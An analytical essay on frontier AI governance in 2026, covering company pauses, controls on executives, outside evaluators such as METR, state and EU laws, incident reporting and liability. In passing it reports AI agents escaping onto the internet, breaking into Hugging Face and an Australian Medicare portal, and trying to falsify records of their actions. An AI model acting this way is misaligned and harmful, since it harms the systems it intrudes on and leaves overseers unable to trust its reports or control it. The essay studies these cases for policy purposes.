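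Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. The delay may have been a precaution, or the company may have had other reasons for it.

These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes accept delays and lost income without a regulator's order. The cancelled release is probably the strongest example, since OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell.

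But the training pauses were short. Suppose the length of the tasks a rival's models can complete doubles every four months. If a developer made no progress for two weeks, that length would grow by about 8% in the meantime. It would grow by 27% in six weeks and nearly triple in six months. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required it to fall far behind.

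OpenAI's two training pauses also came after its models had reached systems that were supposed to be off limits. Thresholds are meant to make a company act before that happens. The changes OpenAI made after July did not stop a model from getting onto the internet in September, although The Insider reports that the company's monitor detected the incident.

The companies' motives are hard to judge from outside. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was short of computing power when it considered slowing down in September. Demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause costs a company less if it can use the same chips to serve customers, so the size of OpenAI's sacrifice is uncertain, though its safety concerns may still have been sincere.

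The pauses also don't refute the prediction that OpenAI's leaders would do whatever they wanted, since they may have wanted to be careful on these occasions. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards rather than reliance on individual restraint, so that cautious developers do not lose ground. Outsiders could help check what a company does during a pause, but safety researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's new outside assessors have too little access.

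The record supports trusting a developer to decide alone to stop, because an unnecessary pause mostly hurts the company. It provides much weaker support for letting the same people decide alone to continue when a mistake could kill many people outside the company and a long delay could cause the company to lose its place at the frontier.

### When the leaders are part of the risk

At lower capability levels, Anthropic worries relatively little about theft by its own staff. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to prevent theft by employees who could get access to the systems that handle model weights, though it still required basic controls on other employees. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the danger from known weapons, which comes mainly from public use of the model.

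That reasoning does not apply to a model that can do the work of a large research team, because a single person could do enormous harm with it. An insider with a less restricted version would not need to get past the public product's safeguards, and might even be able to alter the model to obey the insider. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers of such models limit what all employees and contractors can do, "up to and including the company's CEO" and the engineers with the most access. These limits would probably include rules for internal use, monitoring, and dividing access within the company so that no one person has all of it.

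The case for checks on a chief executive applies however trustworthy that person is. Today, a leader who wanted to use a company's models to seize power or build a weapon would probably need help from many skilled people, any of whom could refuse or warn the public. If models replaced most of those people, the leader would need far fewer accomplices. Checks that rely on staff would also weaken, including Anthropic's practice of showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees.

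InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders argue that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. Several strong companies might prevent any one executive from becoming too powerful. But competition is also the reason Anthropic gives for not promising to pause alone, so relying on competition to control executives could make the other risks worse.

Controls on a chief executive are difficult to run because the people who operate them usually work for the chief executive. OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent, and it checks for models running outside Control Room. These measures could expose a secret project, unless the person behind it also controlled the approvals. OpenAI's framework requires its approach to Critical models to withstand malicious insiders, but does not explain how it would do so if the insider were in charge.

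Anthropic's planned searches of its development logs might expose a dangerous insider, but the company has not promised controls that would bind its chief executive. The chief executive also helps approve the risk report that would assess any such controls. Anthropic's policy requires employee complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to at least one board member, but it has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

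## What outside evaluators and auditors can add

Outside evaluators don't work for the chief executive, so they can question decisions that employees might hesitate to challenge. They can also publish facts that a company might leave out. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a draft that experts wrote for the state in March 2025. The experts used the tobacco and energy industries to show how companies with private data can know far more about a danger than the public does. They thought outside risk assessments could have given officials the evidence they lacked. But frontier developers still control most of what evaluators see, and evaluators can't order a developer to stop.

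### Four kinds of outside check

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs, which need different access and lead to different results.

| Check | Access it needs | What it produces | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The final model, ideally without refusals, and its written reasoning | A judgement of what the model can do | The developer |
| Reviewing a risk argument | The full risk report, the evidence behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Agreement or objections | The executives and board |
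| Auditing compliance | A precise rule, plus logs and records | A finding that the developer kept or broke the rule | The board, or a regulator or court if the rule is law |
| Embedding evaluators in the company | Company accounts and daily contact with staff, for months | Repeated reports, including on problems nobody asked about | The developer, and the public if the evaluators can publish |

Testers need access to the final version of a model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's warning, from its early work on GPT-4, that nobody could reliably judge the launched model's riskier abilities until METR had tested the final version and done its own extra training on it.

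Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR gave each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

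A reviewer of a risk argument checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. The review therefore improved the argument, though a better argument does not by itself make the model safer.

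Auditing compliance requires less judgement about risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations for eleven months, a gap Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. An auditor could have looked for such a gap by comparing a list of all conversations with a list of those the classifiers had screened. A promise to keep risk "low" is harder to audit because it is less definite.

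Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for loss of control because companies make few claims about it that are precise enough to prove or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the danger and finding ways to test them. That seems right for loss of control, which nobody yet knows how to measure. But ordinary audits would still be useful for promises a company has already made precise, as the missing classifiers show.

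### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's two reports of 5 November, on Anthropic's rate of progress and on its August risk report, are the best test so far of what an outsider with good access can add. METR saw extensive internal data and the private version of the risk report. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, even the model code names in METR's report were ones Anthropic had chosen to share, and they differed from those used inside the company.

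The private risk report was particularly useful because it showed that Anthropic was less sure that acceleration was below a doubling than it had told the public. Someone with only the public version could not have found this discrepancy. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as ETV Bharat reported. METR disputed how close Anthropic was to the automated research threshold, but agreed that the risk was low.

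Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. The review may have influenced the decision, but it can't fully explain it, because Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold.

### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

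The redactions matter most for METR's conclusion about the future. METR found no convincing evidence that shortages of computing power or data, or a lack of better methods, would significantly slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. A government deciding how quickly to prepare would want to know whether that is true. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and that METR was not confident in the conclusion. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't tell whether METR missed an obstacle that another expert would have noticed.

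Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's policy, justified the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own research, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The safety reason is serious, because a detailed explanation of why research has sped up could also show others how to do the same. But it would justify hiding almost any strong evidence about automated research, and the company also has commercial reasons to hide the same evidence, so outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. A regulator or a second group of evaluators could check METR's reasoning by reading the full report in confidence, without revealing the details to competitors.

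Cotra argues that published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. She offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a better example. METR explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. It was probably easier to be open about that attack because the evidence was about what agents had done wrong, whereas the evidence at Anthropic was about how to build better models faster.

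Companies may also want to influence how a report reads. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions were unaffected. But a change of emphasis can affect what a busy official remembers, and a list of redactions would not reveal that change.

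### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has passed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version. The redaction condition makes sense because outsiders can check a nearly complete report for themselves. In other cases, Anthropic can choose to have a review, as it did with METR, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can require one.

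The first condition is weaker because it depends on Anthropic's own judgement. In August the company decided that its models were below the threshold, so this rule did not require a review, but METR thought the models might already have crossed it. Outside review is most useful when the company's own answer is close or disputed, so the policy could require one whenever Anthropic privately considers it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold.

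It is unclear whether the rule now applies, because Anthropic says the company has met the threshold but Claude Mythos 5.2 has not. If the rule applies only once a particular model has met the threshold, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on its current models without a compulsory review.

### After the promises of September

In his essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to independent reviews but does not clearly explain how to carry them out.

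The negotiations were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

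Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. But Reuters had seen a contract under which evaluators needed a company's consent to publish anything confidential.

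Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

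These terms look better than those for the November study, which Anthropic calls a separate project. In that study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Whether the new terms are better in practice depends mainly on whether METR can now publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions, but they receive less information. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic can therefore block publication of the review of its weapons safeguards, which were missing from 133 million conversations.

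Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is expected to test models and attack their safeguards.

The size of METR's team is another limit. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks have larger teams and decades of experience with inspections, and he thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. But John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

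A small team can still find common problems if it chooses what to examine at random. Suppose it examines 5% of a company's safety decisions and recognises every violation it sees. If the company has broken its rules 50 times, the team has a 92% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the company has broken them only once, the chance is 5%. The team might therefore discover that the company routinely skips its tests, but it could easily miss a single act of sabotage.

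### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Financial independence removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves another, because an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill may also lose access to its models. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reported. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models and protecting evaluators from retaliation.

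California has started to regulate AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of them, and Senate Bill 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test developers against safety standards. Both are law, and Governor Gavin Newsom has sped up work to implement them. The standards matter more than the registry, because a list of who does audits gives little evidence of their quality.

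An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers that passed such an audit some protection from lawsuits. An offer like this encourages companies to get audited, but also to look for the most lenient auditor. If that auditor makes a mistake, anyone harmed as a result may find it harder to win compensation.

In November 2026 a panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that California go further and make independent audits compulsory, as they are under an Illinois law. The state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or expertise. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. Legislators can't introduce bills to enact these proposals until 7 December.

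Having the state assign auditors is the most direct answer to the problem Saurous described. If a company can't choose its auditor, the auditor won't lose its next job by displeasing the company. Licensing alone would not solve the problem, since a developer could still choose the friendliest licensed auditor. But for assignment to work, state officials would need to know enough to match auditors with companies, and the law would have to guarantee access so that a developer could not quietly obstruct an auditor it disliked.

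The panel would also add a surcharge to the fees companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would make thorough audits slightly more expensive. A company could reduce the surcharge by buying a cheaper audit, unless the state set a minimum standard for audits.

There may not be enough qualified outside auditors. If five developers each needed a separate team of six, they would need 30 people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's rules, says the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The careers of its contributors show how much competition there is for this expertise. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an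 adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it.

### Private auditors or a public regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a member of Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already proposed private auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Under their proposal, a government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed.

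Using private evaluators would give a government access to expertise that it could not easily hire. A private firm can offer higher salaries and change its tests without waiting for new legislation. A developer might also share more with a specialist firm it pays than with officials who might prosecute it.

But the government has to tell good private regulators from bad ones, which is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and a lenient one allows 1%. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one still has a 90% chance, so their records will probably look identical. Meanwhile, developers would have a reason to choose the lenient regulator, which is likely to be cheaper and faster.

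A government could look for other evidence, such as near misses, or have a second firm repeat some of the audits. It could also plant a known fault in a test system to see whether the auditor finds it. These checks require officials with technical knowledge, so private regulators reduce the government's need for experts but do not eliminate it. The panel's idea of assigning auditors would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient one, but would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hoped would improve the methods.

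An audit can also do harm by making people too confident. Suppose 10 out of every 100 risk reports contain a serious mistake and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving three. If developers start to rely on the reviewer and become careless, so that 30 reports contain a serious mistake, the reviewer will miss nine. The public would then be hardly safer than with careful developers and no reviewer, but would probably feel much safer. Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating plainly what they did not examine, as METR did in November.

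A public regulator has the legal power to demand documents, return without an invitation and penalise a company that refuses, and it does not need the company's business. But it hires slowly and is exposed to political pressure, and the current US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Auditors and a regulator can work together if the auditors do the technical work and the regulator receives their full findings and decides how to act on them. Otherwise, even a very good auditor can only advise the company or warn the public, and in November Anthropic decided how much of the warning to make public.

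## Which legal duties apply, and what triggers them

A regulator can act on an auditor's findings only if a law covers the company and imposes a duty the regulator can enforce. In the United States, such laws come mostly from the states. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy as largely voluntary, and Congress has not passed the bills that would impose binding duties. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat much of its wording. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

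Each law needs a trigger, which is a fact about a company, a model or its use that makes a duty apply. If the trigger is badly chosen, the law may not cover a dangerous system at all.

### Compute, money, capability and use

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. All three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach it. The developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips. More compute has generally produced more capable models.

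But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations in three years with a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. The state laws count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute customers use to run the model.

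Financial thresholds can exempt universities and small firms. The states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This excludes a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell yet. New York's original bill would have covered that start-up, because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Compute spending is a better guide to what a company is building, although revenue is usually easier to establish from its accounts.

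A trigger based on tested capability would track the danger most closely. It would cover a small company with a dangerous model and exempt a large company with a harmless one. However, developers can't get test results until they have a model to test, which is too late for duties that should apply from the start of training. The results may also be as unclear as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and a court would struggle to penalise a company on such evidence. Developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly if a worrying result triggered a duty.

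A law can instead apply to particular uses, such as choosing job applicants or running a power grid. Such a law covers ordinary models in risky settings and leaves developers free to experiment, but it does little about criminals, who will ignore it, or about a developer's own research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), point out that rules on use can burden industry as much as rules on models, and often more.

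SB 53's criteria for updating its definitions help explain why lawmakers preferred compute and revenue to capability. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue meet all three criteria fairly well, while capability meets them poorly. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

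### What the four laws require

The table covers the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk. "Large" means a developer above the revenue line.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | General-purpose model trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if the developer is large | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; summarise risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
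| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | California's duties without the whistleblower rules; file a statement of ownership; pay a share of the regulator's costs | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | California's duties; file a statement of ownership; pay a share of costs; yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
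| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can add other models | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure it; report serious incidents. The Code adds a written framework and a report on each model | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

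The American laws have the same core because New York and Illinois built on California's text. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

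New York weakened its RAISE Act, bringing it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table.

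These sums are small for the biggest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion for the same company. A state could allege several violations at once, and a developer publicly found to have broken its safety promises might lose customers, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

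Any developer above the compute threshold must report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers. Smaller developers above the threshold therefore have these duties without a matching fine.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must judge whether the developer has substantially complied. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework that it followed faithfully. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and the law entitles state officials only to that version.

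### How a developer's own thresholds become law

In the three states, a large developer's list of duties stays the same when its model becomes dangerous. It must publish a framework, report on new models and summarise the risks of internal use even if its best model could not help anyone make a weapon.

A model's capabilities affect a large developer's legal duties through its published framework, because the developer must follow the thresholds and safeguards it sets there. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until the model's filters pass a certain test. If the company breaks that promise, which it used to keep only by choice, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

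The company still decides what to promise. SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds or the safeguards, and a vague promise is hard to break. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could legally move a threshold it was approaching. New York's law requires slightly more, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, but it also sets no minimum level of safety.

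*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's rules, defends this division of labour. Because companies have most of the expertise, the report would let them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It also treats SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable first step when nobody knows which safeguards work best, but it lets developers set the standard of safety until a later law changes it.

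The AI Act gives capability a larger role, since measured capability can override training compute in either direction. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold after considering its abilities, its autonomy and how many people use it. Compute still determines most classifications, because the Commission does not have to prove anything about the abilities of a model above the threshold.

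The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. The state frameworks must cover internal use, and large developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from that use every three months. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they might not cover a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Firms that build on other companies' models are mostly outside the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. This exclusion makes sense for a bank with a customer-service chatbot, but less sense for a firm that gives an existing model new tools that make it far better at hacking.

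### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be better to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI than to regulate models or uses, the two options under debate. Legal duties could apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. These duties would cover everything the company does that could be dangerous, including training, guarding its weights and using unreleased models.

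Much of the danger depends on the company as a whole rather than on any one model. Poor security exposes all of a company's models, and a chief executive with too much power is a problem whichever model is newest. A company can also pass a threshold before its latest model does, as Anthropic said it had in November.

A different argument for looking beyond models comes from a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine improvements that don't come from the trained model itself, which they call non-model gains:

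- Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.
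- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment.

These gains make tests before release less reliable because a developer can't try every tool, dataset and computing budget that someone else might use. They also cost little compared with training a model, and a successful software design can spread freely. Goemans and colleagues therefore want rules for companies, systems, agents and cloud services as well as for models. They expect model-level rules to remain important, but to adapt so that they are based on what a particular attacker could get from a model with a given amount of time and money.

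The main objection to basing duties on a company's spending is that the danger comes from what its models can do. A spending rule would cover a company that spends billions on harmless models but miss a small laboratory with one model that could help someone build a weapon. Better tools don't remove the difference between weak and strong models, because a weak model usually gains less from them. A spending rule also wouldn't establish which safeguards a model needs, since that depends on the model's capabilities.

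A law can use both size and capability, for different purposes. Size is a good way to decide which companies must test their models, report incidents and accept inspections, since it is known in advance. Capability is a better basis for deciding how strong the safeguards must be. The state laws use size to decide which companies have these duties, and leave developers to decide how strong their safeguards must be. A law that also let a regulator designate a smaller company with an unusually dangerous model, as the AI Act does, would address the most serious objection to using size.

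### The Medicare portal and what reporting is for

An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and said it had not been adequately disclosed. It ordered a rapid review, which published 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.

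A late or incomplete report harms the victim first. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't fix the weakness, work out what the agent copied or warn the people affected. Other organisations with the same weakness also remain exposed. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can also spot a pattern that none of them would notice alone.

The American laws might not have produced a timely report. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident normally involves death, injury, or damage large enough to count as catastrophic. If nobody was hurt, an intrusion like the one in Australia would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their actions,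 so that attack might have qualified, but a lawyer could dispute whether it showed a materially higher risk.

The treatment of stolen weights is even harder to defend. In all three states, theft of a model's weights is a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty to report the theft to the state as a critical incident until someone was hurt. The European Code of Practice asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

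Reporting deadlines also matter, though less than these definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery, compared with New York's 72 hours. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so a developer that discovered a similar attack on the first day could wait until it was over to report it and still meet California's deadline.

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which reviews them and can pass them to other American authorities. SB 53 imposes no general duty to tell the victim or a foreign government. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality protects details that could help an attacker, but it also means an organisation in another country may learn nothing from a report that concerns it.

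On the day it released the review, Australia announced that it would legislate. Frontier AI companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and allow independent evaluation. They would also have to report incidents to the government quickly, publish safety frameworks and respond to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

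So far this is only a plan. The government published no draft law, starting date or trigger. It promised "significant penalties" without giving an amount or saying whether directors would be liable. Piper Alderman lists compute, capability and revenue among the possible tests for which companies the law would cover. If Australia chose a revenue test like California's, the law would cover OpenAI but might not cover a smaller developer whose agents did the same thing.

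Australia also has to decide how much to protect companies that report their own problems. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company in enforcement. The announcement did not mention these protections, though the government accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar ones. Without them, a company may not report a near miss, but if they are too broad, a company could disclose serious misconduct mainly to protect itself. One solution would be to protect early reports of near misses, which are hard to discover any other way, while keeping full penalties for a company that hides an incident that caused real harm.

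### Who pays for the harm

Reporting helps limit an injury, but neither it nor the state laws compensate the people injured. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. Public authorities may bring other kinds of case, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. But a suit under SB 53 can win at most $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't reserve any of that money for victims.

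Victims therefore depend mainly on ordinary liability law, which the three state laws leave in place. In most cases they would have to prove negligence: that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The first is hard to prove because the company holds most of the evidence about what it knew, and courts have little experience deciding what reasonable care means for a frontier model. The second is hard because a developer can blame the criminal who misused its model or the hospital that failed to update its software. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

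Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. American courts have long applied this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It gives a company a reason to avoid activities that remain dangerous however carefully it carries them out. But it could make a developer pay for misuse it had no practical way to prevent, and discourage it from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to other people.

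The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for only some AI harms. Harm caused by agents that a developer runs itself is a good candidate. When OpenAI runs a test and its agents break into another company, no customer chose the task and the victim could not have supervised the agents. Negligence fits better when a criminal gets past reasonable safeguards on a public product, because the criminal is also to blame and the court can examine how good the safeguards were.

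### When the damage is larger than the company

Neither rule works well if the developer can't pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and each year has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year.

Suppose the company could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $300 million a year. The safeguard would be well worth its cost because it would prevent $500 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $50 million. Under negligence, it might save the full $100 million, if a court then considered the company careful enough to owe nothing. A company that cared only about its own costs would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

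Compulsory insurance can help with insurable accidents. The developer pays for the risk before anyone is hurt, victims have someone solvent to claim from, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the company's safeguards. The institute recommends requiring insurance for certain uses of AI. But insurers usually set prices from records of past accidents, which hardly exist for AI, and no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim.

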